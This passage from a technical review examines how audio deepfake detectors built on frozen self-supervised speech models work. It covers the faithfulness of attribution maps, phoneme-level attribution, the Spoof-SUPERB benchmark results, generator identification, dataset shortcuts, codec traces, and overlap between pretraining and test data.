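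In a follow-up, *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a reference to compare the maps with by passing real recordings through vocoders and marking the 5% of spectrogram points that changed most. The maps from DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and AttnLRP (which passes the score back layer by layer) barely overlapped with these points. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 6.5% to 8.3% on one dataset and 4.2% to 5.8% on another, while choosing 5% of the points at random would score about 5%. The maps also looked alike for two vocoders that had left very different traces in the same recording.

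That is a poor result, but the reference marks where the vocoder changed the audio, and a detector may rely on only a few of those places. Even a faithful map of such a detector would overlap little with the reference. GATR was not among the methods tested.

Attribution maps can also change substantially while the prediction stays the same. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) found this in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* when they slightly altered recordings given to detectors of synthetic songs.

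### From moments to speech sounds

*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) averages the attribution over each speech sound, since vowels, consonants and pauses are easier to discuss than frame numbers. To locate the sounds, one program transcribes each recording and another aligns the transcript with the audio. The detector is frozen WavLM Base+ with one convolutional layer, an average over time and a linear classifier, and it has an EER of 8.52% on the ASVspoof 5 test set.

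Taylor and colleagues used Grad-CAM and did not test its faithfulness. For this design they may not need to, at least for the back end. With *a<sub>k</sub>*(*t*) as the output of the convolutional layer's channel *k* at frame *t*, the score is

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{512} w_k\,a_k(t)$$

The inner sum is the contribution of frame *t*. When applied to the layer's final output, Grad-CAM computes this sum up to a constant factor, though it usually sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is close to an exact division of the score, which none of the methods can produce for AASIST, but it still starts from WavLM's mixed frame vectors. The classifier also has separate outputs for real and fake, each with its own map. A frame can raise both outputs, and only the difference between them affects the verdict.

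Taylor and colleagues found that the attribution of a speech sound depends on the attack. The effect was largest for the vowel in "go", where the attack explained 13.5% of the variation, followed by other vowels and by consonants such as "s" and "f". A sound that mattered equally for every attack would have a percentage of zero, however important it was. Attribution for real speech peaked near the boundaries between sounds, at a median distance of about 10–15 milliseconds, while attribution for fake speech peaked inside the sounds, about 37–56 milliseconds from a boundary. WavLM's frames are 20 milliseconds apart, so the map cannot resolve the shorter distance.

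Non-speech received 7% to 25% of the attribution towards real, depending on the attack. The share was lowest for A21, a neural synthesiser, and highest for A20, which joins recorded snippets and adds an adversarial filter. Because these are shares of the total, an attack with longer pauses gets a larger share even if each silent frame counts the same. Dividing each share by the length of the pauses would show whether the silent frames themselves count more in some attacks. Taylor and colleagues leave removing individual sounds to future work.

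Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, came closer to such a test. Their detector has one attention query for each of 61 speech sounds, and each query gathers information from frozen XLS-R vectors. They trained separate copies on ASVspoof 2019, each limited to the queries for one group of sounds. The copy with only stops, such as "p" and "t", had an EER of about 6.6%, and the copy with only vowels had about 8.2%. The copies for nasals, fricatives and the silence-related symbols had EERs in between. The full detector had an EER of 7.46%, although it used one attention head while the copies used eight.

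Vowels come last here, whereas they showed the strongest differences between attacks in Taylor and colleagues' detector. Chhibber and colleagues conclude that the evidence concentrates in sounds that synthesisers reproduce badly, but caution that vowels and stops also differ in how often they occur. A more basic problem is that the query for "t" can draw on every frame, and nothing in training forces it to use the frames in which somebody says "t". The seven copies may therefore all be the same general detector, which would explain why they perform so similarly. To find out how much stops contribute, Chhibber and colleagues would have to withhold the frames of all other sounds, preferably before XLS-R mixes information across frames.

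## What speech models learn about synthetic voices without being trained to detect them

A small classifier can separate real from fake voices using a frozen speech model, so pretraining on ordinary speech may have produced a feature for synthetic speech. Such a feature would be emergent, because the model was never trained to detect fakes. A detector built on it should recognise fakes even from generators developed after the detector was trained.

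King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, points out that self-supervised speech models learn only from real speech, provided that synthetic speech has not yet leaked into their training data. A feature that separates real from synthetic voices would then have to come from learning what real speech is like.

A successful probe may be relying on a shortcut such as silence, so its success alone does not show that a speech model has learned a feature for synthetic speech. To be convincing, such a feature would have to work on unfamiliar generators and new recording sources, and probes would have to find it much more easily in the pretrained model than in an untrained copy. It also should not depend on a cue that merely accompanies synthesis in one dataset.

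### Twenty frozen models on eight test sets

Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026), in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared 20 pretrained models under the same conditions in a benchmark called Spoof-SUPERB. Each detector learns a weighted sum of a frozen model's layers, averages it over time and passes it to a small classifier. They trained every detector on ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on eight sets, including In-the-Wild, the social media collection Deepfake-Eval-2024, and ASVspoof 2019 recordings with added babble noise or reverberation that takes six seconds to fade.

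The models fall into groups by pretraining objective. Generative models reconstruct hidden or future parts of the audio. Discriminative models, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, identify the right target for a hidden stretch of audio. Hybrid models combine the two objectives and also learn from general audio. The table shows selected EERs in percent.

| Model | Objective | Hours of pretraining audio | ASVspoof 2019 | With noise or reverberation | In-the-Wild | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Mean of eight sets |
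|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | Discriminative | 436,000 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 20.1 | 45.4 | 17.4 |
| UniSpeech-SAT | Discriminative | Over 60,000 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 16.8 | 49.8 | 19.5 |
| WavLM Large | Discriminative | 94,000 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| HuBERT Large | Discriminative | 60,000 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 21.0 | 53.0 | 22.7 |
| HuBERT Base | Discriminative | 960 | 4.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 | 53.7 | 25.9 |
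| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Discriminative | 60,000 | 7.7 | 30.4 | 40.5 | 55.8 | 28.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Discriminative | 960 | 4.7 | 32.9 | 40.9 | 57.0 | 28.4 |
| DeCoAR 2.0 | Generative | 960 | 7.6 | 22.1 | 35.0 | 49.8 | 28.7 |
| TERA | Generative | 960 | 9.1 | 57.6 | 39.9 | 54.3 | 36.2 |
| Filter-bank energies | None | None | 42.8 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 47.1 | 46.5 |

The eleven discriminative models average 24.4%, the two hybrid models 28.4% and the seven generative models 33.9%. Ali and colleagues conclude that large discriminative models are best, but the generative models are older and smaller, and none was trained on more than 960 hours of audio. Among models with 12 transformer layers trained on 960 hours of speech, the generative DeCoAR 2.0 (28.7%) does about as well as wav2vec 2.0 Base (28.4%) and about three points worse than HuBERT Base.

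The pretraining audio seems to matter more than the objective. XLS-R and wav2vec 2.0 Large have the same objective and nearly the same size, but their means are 11 points apart. XLS-R was trained on seven times as much audio in many more languages, so the gap could be due to the amount of audio, its variety, or both. wav2vec 2.0 Large did no better than Base, though it was trained on over 60 times as many hours of the same kind of audio. Ali and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

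They also conclude that generative models collapse on degraded audio while discriminative ones are resilient. TERA, a generative model, does collapse. Its EER rises by 48 points, though they report 31 because they measure the rise from its result on ASVspoof 2021. But the EER of wav2vec 2.0 Base, a discriminative model, rises by 28 points, and that of DeCoAR 2.0, a generative one, rises by 15, so the training objective doesn't determine robustness. On the compressed recordings in ASVspoof 5, the average EER was 13.5% for XLS-R, 18.1% for WavLM Large and 33.3% for the generative model APC.

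The Deepfake-Eval-2024 results are the strongest evidence against a general feature, because no model had an EER below 40%. Three models had an EER of exactly 49.800%, possibly because their detectors gave most recordings nearly the same score. The classifier could also have failed to use a feature that is present because the recordings differ too much from ASVspoof 2019 in background and sound quality.

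### The missing untrained network

Spoof-SUPERB's only baseline without pretraining uses filter-bank energies, which measure the sound energy in each frequency band. This baseline is too weak to show what pretraining contributes. Its equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof 2019 is 42.8%, while Müller and colleagues reached 15.1% on the same dataset using only the length of the opening silence.

A copy of XLS-R with random weights would be a better baseline, but no published study of spoofing detection seems to include one. The benchmark still offers indirect evidence that what a model learns in pretraining affects detection. XLS-R and wav2vec 2.0 Large have essentially the same architecture, and Ali and colleagues gave them the same back end and training data, so most of the 11-point gap between them must come from pretraining, unless it is an accident of the single run. The gap doesn't show that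 pretraining teaches a model a feature for synthetic speech.

### A model trained to transcribe

Whisper is a speech recogniser trained on recordings paired with text. Transcription depends much more on the words than on how natural the voice sounds, so one might expect Whisper to retain less evidence of synthesis than a self-supervised model.

In *Spooftral*, Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026) studied Voxtral, an audio-language model that feeds the output of a Whisper-based encoder through an adapter into a language model. They froze the whole model and trained linear probes on the time-averaged output at two points in the model.

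| Test set | EER after the adapter | EER after the language model |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 5.48% | 7.17% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.57% | 17.34% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 9.64% | 19.20% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 9.75% | 19.09% |

On ASVspoof 5, the probe after the adapter does about as well as Serrano and colleagues' probes on the best layers of WavLM Base (9.5%) and XLS-R (9.1%). Other kinds of training besides predicting hidden audio can therefore leave usable evidence. But Weizman and colleagues note that Voxtral's pretraining data include text-to-speech output, so King's assumption does not hold for this model. A probe on the original Whisper encoder would be a cleaner test, if its training data are free of synthetic speech.

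The language model makes the evidence harder for a linear probe to use, which Weizman and colleagues attribute to the model's focus on meaning. The evidence can still be recovered with light fine-tuning, after which the full system had an EER of 4.25% on ASVspoof 5, compared with 5.08% for a version without the language model.

### Naming the generator without training

In *TADA*, Stan, Combei and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in frozen features without training a classifier. They collected 741,000 fake recordings from 243 systems in five datasets and discarded the real speech. They averaged the output of an early layer of w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech model with 600 million parameters, over each recording. To identify the system that generated a new fake, they looked at the 21 most similar labelled recordings.

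This simple method reached an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. With only ten labelled recordings per system, it reached 0.59, whereas random guessing among 243 systems would score about 0.004. It also scored 0.74 on 20 systems that all imitate the same woman, so it does more than recognise the speaker.

Stan and colleagues also held back 20 systems and tried to flag their output as unfamiliar. They measured each recording's average distance to its nearest neighbours and set a threshold using half of the held-back systems. The F1 score on the other half was 0.84.

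These results show that frozen features distinguish generators from one another, but they are not evidence that the features separate fake from real speech. The results may also depend on the datasets, because systems in the same dataset often share source recordings and processing, and the method rarely confused systems from different datasets. To test whether the method recognises the type of generator, Stan and colleagues used six architectures that occur in several datasets. With random splits, the F1 score was 0.99. When the labelled examples came from one dataset and the test recordings from two others, the score fell to 0.30, and the method assigned most recordings to the most common class.

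### Which generator properties the features capture

Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models*, removed most of these differences between datasets. They trained four text-to-speech architectures on the same 24 hours of one woman's speech, saved nine versions of each during training and added the official release. They identified the architecture by nearest-neighbour classification on frozen features from w2v-BERT 2.0 and the two-billion-parameter XLS-R. The table gives the F1 scores.

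| Condition | XLS-R | w2v-BERT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each architecture with its usual vocoder | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Three architectures share one vocoder | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Test speech uses another architecture's vocoder | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Test speech imitates a second speaker | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Labelled examples come from untrained generators | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The fourth architecture, VITS, has a built-in vocoder and kept it when the other three shared one. If the features captured only the vocoder, those three would be indistinguishable and the score would drop to about 0.5. It stayed at 0.94, so the features also capture traces of the stage that turns text into a spectrogram. The drop after swapping vocoders shows that vocoder traces still have a large influence.

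The features also depend on the speaker and the sentence. Adapting the generators to a second voice reduced the XLS-R score to 0.36. When the same sentences could appear in both the labelled and test recordings, the XLS-R score for identifying the exact saved version fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The nearest neighbour was probably sometimes a recording of the same sentence by another system.

The untrained generators in the last row produce noise, and their output says little about trained ones. A score of exactly 0.10 is what results from assigning every recording to the same one of four equally common architectures. (This experiment is no substitute for an untrained speech model, because Pîrlogeanu and colleagues randomised the generators and left the feature extractor pretrained.)

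### One general feature or many specific ones

A probe may have learned a separate signature for each training attack instead of one general feature. To distinguish the two cases, researchers could compare the directions that lead from real speech to each attack in the frozen features:

$$d_a = \mu_a - \mu_{\text{real}}$$

Here μ<sub>a</sub> is the average vector of attack *a* and μ<sub>real</sub> is the average vector of real speech. The directions for different attacks should be similar if the model has one general feature for synthetic speech, and should differ if it has only attack-specific features.

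The cosine between two such directions needs a careful baseline, because both start from the same point. If μ<sub>a</sub>, μ<sub>b</sub> and μ<sub>real</sub> are three unrelated vectors of equal length *r*, at right angles to each other, the cosine is

$$\frac{d_a\cdot d_b}{\lVert d_a\rVert\,\lVert d_b\rVert} = \frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2}\,r\cdot\sqrt{2}\,r} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A cosine of 0.5 could arise without any shared feature. To test for one, researchers could repeat the calculation with each attack, instead of real speech, as the starting point. If there were a general feature, the cosines would be clearly higher when real speech is the starting point. Researchers could also check directly by training a probe on one attack and testing it on all the others.

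Nobody seems to have published either test, but some results bear on the question. *Evidence Subspace Projection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the neuron-counting study, described each type of attack in ASVspoof 5 by how its activation pattern differs from those of the other types. In frozen XLS-R, the pattern for ordinary text-to-speech pointed towards real speech (cosine 0.73), while the pattern for adversarially filtered fakes pointed towards spoofed speech (0.56). HuBERT gave similar results. Part of this contrast comes from the method, which subtracts whatever the two types have in common. When Xiao and colleagues compared text-to-speech with voice conversion alone, the text-to-speech cosine in XLS-R fell to 0.28. The result is consistent with several specific features, but also with a single feature that is weaker in better synthesisers.

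Another result suggests that different speech models use different evidence. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, fine-tuned XLS-R and the Whisper encoder on mixtures of speech and background sounds. The two had similar EERs on fake speech (21.2% and 23.2%). Removing everything below 800 Hz raised the EER to 32.5% for XLS-R but only to 26.7% for Whisper, whose EER rose most when the band above 7,200 Hz was removed. Fine-tuning may have created this difference, so the result is weak evidence about the frozen models. Both detectors also had high EERs (36.7% and 41.4%) on a podcast-style generator that was absent from the training data, compared with under 5% on fakes from sources they had trained on.

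### Dataset shortcuts

If the frozen features separate real from fake speech only through cues specific to one dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset should fail on other sources, and do worse than chance where a cue reverses. Silence is one such cue, because its association with real and fake speech reverses between ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild.

In Spoof-SUPERB, classifiers trained on untrimmed ASVspoof 2019 recordings have an EER on In-the-Wild of 16.8% with UniSpeech-SAT and 20.1% with XLS-R. Silence can't explain these results, so both models must provide other evidence that is also useful on In-the-Wild. Silence is harder to rule out as the explanation for wav2vec 2.0 Base, because its EER rises from 4.7% to 40.9% on In-the-Wild.

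Adding varied training data doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts. In *A Comparison of SSL-Based Feature Extractors and Back-End Classifiers for Spoofing Detection*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned XLS-R on ASVspoof 5 and then on a mixture that also included MLAAD, a multilingual collection of fakes. The mixture lowered the equal error rate (EER) on In-the-Wild from 3.96% to 2.02% but raised it on ASVspoof 5 from 4.73% to 12.37%. The increase came entirely from compressed recordings, while the EER on uncompressed ones fell from 0.95% to 0.53%. The detector's internal vectors also clustered by dataset. The detector may have learned from the mixture to associate a recording's sound quality with its real or fake label.

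### Traces of the vocoder or codec

A vocoder or neural codec (a network that compresses audio and rebuilds the waveform) leaves traces in any recording that passes through it, even a real one. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, argue that most detectors respond to these traces and hardly at all to flaws in the synthesised speech itself. If so, those detectors should label real speech as fake once it has passed through a neural codec.

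When the real test recordings in ASVspoof 2019 were passed through several neural codecs and the fakes were left unchanged, recent detectors built on self-supervised models became much less accurate with every codec except the Descript Audio Codec. If phone and messaging services adopted neural codecs, these detectors could mistake ordinary calls for fakes.

The experiment shows what the detectors use, but they were never trained on neurally coded real speech labeled "real", so their training did not require them to separate coding from synthesis. The frozen features may contain evidence of both. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues' result supports this, because the features still distinguished generators that shared a vocoder. But that result only shows that the features contain traces other than the vocoder's, not that those traces distinguish synthetic voices from real ones.

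Dao and colleagues' results on ASVspoof 5, where Wang and colleagues applied codecs to both real and fake test recordings, also fit the argument. With the mixed training data, the EER was 3.33% after MP3 compression, 27.11% after the neural codec Encodec and 32.32% after both. Encodec may make the real recordings look synthetic, hide the original vocoder's traces in the fakes, or both. The EER can't distinguish these effects, but comparing each class's average score before and after coding could.

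Cuccovillo and colleagues recommend adding neurally coded real speech to the training data and labelling it as real. The data used to post-train XLS-R instead treats vocoded copies of real recordings as artificial. The post-trained model's low error rates show that vocoder traces help detect today's fakes, but it would probably also classify real phone calls as fake if they were neurally coded.

If the useful traces are in the waveform, a model may not need to specialise in speech to represent them. *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge* (2025) reports that models pretrained on general audio generalised better to out-of-domain data than speech-specific models. The results in Spoof-SUPERB only partly support this. Its two hybrid models, trained on both speech and general audio, ranked in the middle overall, but one, SSAST, had the lowest EER on Deepfake-Eval-2024 (40.2%).

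### A sense of what is unusual

A model trained on a lot of real speech may process unfamiliar audio differently. A classifier could then detect fakes because they are unusual, even if the model has no feature specific to synthesis. If this explanation is right, the classifier should also mistake unusual-sounding real recordings for fakes, broader pretraining should reduce these mistakes, and better synthesisers should be harder to detect.

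Several results fit the idea that speech models separate real from synthetic voices by how familiar the audio is. Staněk and colleagues' detectors mistook real recordings in unfamiliar codecs for fakes, although those detectors were fine-tuned. In Spoof-SUPERB, XLS-R, which had the most pretraining audio, coped best with noise and reverberation, while wav2vec 2.0 Large, which learned only from audiobooks, had an equal error rate of 30.4%. In Xiao and colleagues' analysis of frozen models, the voice converter A06 was much closer to real speech than fakes made with other vocoders were (cosine similarity of 0.61, compared with an average of 0.07). A06 reuses part of the original human signal, so its output should be the most familiar of the fakes.

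All of these results also have other explanations. Broad pretraining could sharpen a feature specific to synthesis, and A06 may leave fewer vocoder traces. A more direct test would use wav2vec 2.0's pretraining task, hiding parts of real and fake recordings and comparing how well the model identifies the missing sounds. Higher loss on fakes would suggest that they are unusual. Loss could also be lower, since a synthesiser may produce more regular speech than a person, and the slightly more focused attention that Mallat and colleagues found on fakes might reflect this. No study of frozen models seems to have reported this comparison.

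In a related approach, Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2024) compare a recording with genuine recordings of the claimed speaker and treat a mismatch as a sign of a fake (*Training-Free Deepfake Voice Recognition by Leveraging Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models*). Their method needs no fake training data and no feature that indicates synthesis, but it only works when genuine recordings of the speaker are available.

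### Overlap between pretraining and test data

XLS-R's pretraining data include Multilingual LibriSpeech (MLS), the source of the real speech in ASVspoof 5, so they may include some of the real test recordings. The fakes clone speakers from the same corpus, so the pretraining data may include speakers from both classes, but only the real class contains the original recordings. If this overlap helps detection, the advantage should appear on ASVspoof 5 but not on datasets from other sources.

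In Spoof-SUPERB, XLS-R has the lowest EER on ASVspoof 5, at 14.4%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but note that XLS-R also does well on other datasets. It has the lowest EER on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set, where the real speech does not come from audiobooks. Overlap therefore can't explain its general advantage, though it could still lower its EER on ASVspoof 5.

Comparing the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT gives a rough test of whether overlap between training and test data helps. The Base versions learned only from LibriSpeech, whose speakers do not appear in the ASVspoof 5 test set. The Large versions learned from 60,000 hours of LibriVox audiobooks, the source of MLS, and have probably processed many of its recordings. If this overlap helped, the Large versions should improve on the Base versions more on ASVspoof 5 than elsewhere. But HuBERT Large's EER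 was 11% lower than Base's on ASVspoof 5 and 23% lower on In-the-Wild, and wav2vec 2.0 Large did slightly worse than Base on ASVspoof 5 (20.0% against 18.7%). This suggests that the overlap did not help much, although the versions also differ in size.

Dao and colleagues found a different ranking after fine-tuning on the mixture with MLAAD. XLS-R was the best of four models on every other English test set but the worst on ASVspoof 5, with an EER of 12.37% compared with 7.41% for wav2vec 2.0 Large. They suggest that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT benefited from pretraining on audiobooks that were also used to build several of the attack systems. But XLS-R was also pretrained on audiobooks, and its EER without MLAAD was only 4.73%, so its weakness on compressed audio is a likelier cause. They did not test the other three models without MLAAD.

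*Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) reports that a large model pretrained on only 960 hours of LibriSpeech did worse than models with broader pretraining, and attributes this to the narrow data. Less overlap between the pretraining data and the test set could also explain the result. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) used Base models pretrained on LibriSpeech, which complies with the challenge's rule against overlap but limits how much the models can learn.

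A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and change the recordings. LibriVox volunteers still publish audiobooks, so researchers could collect readings released after XLS-R's pretraining and compare their scores with those of MLS recordings by the same readers. If the older recordings score as more genuine, XLS-R's results on ASVspoof 5 are inflated, and the difference between the scores would indicate by how much.
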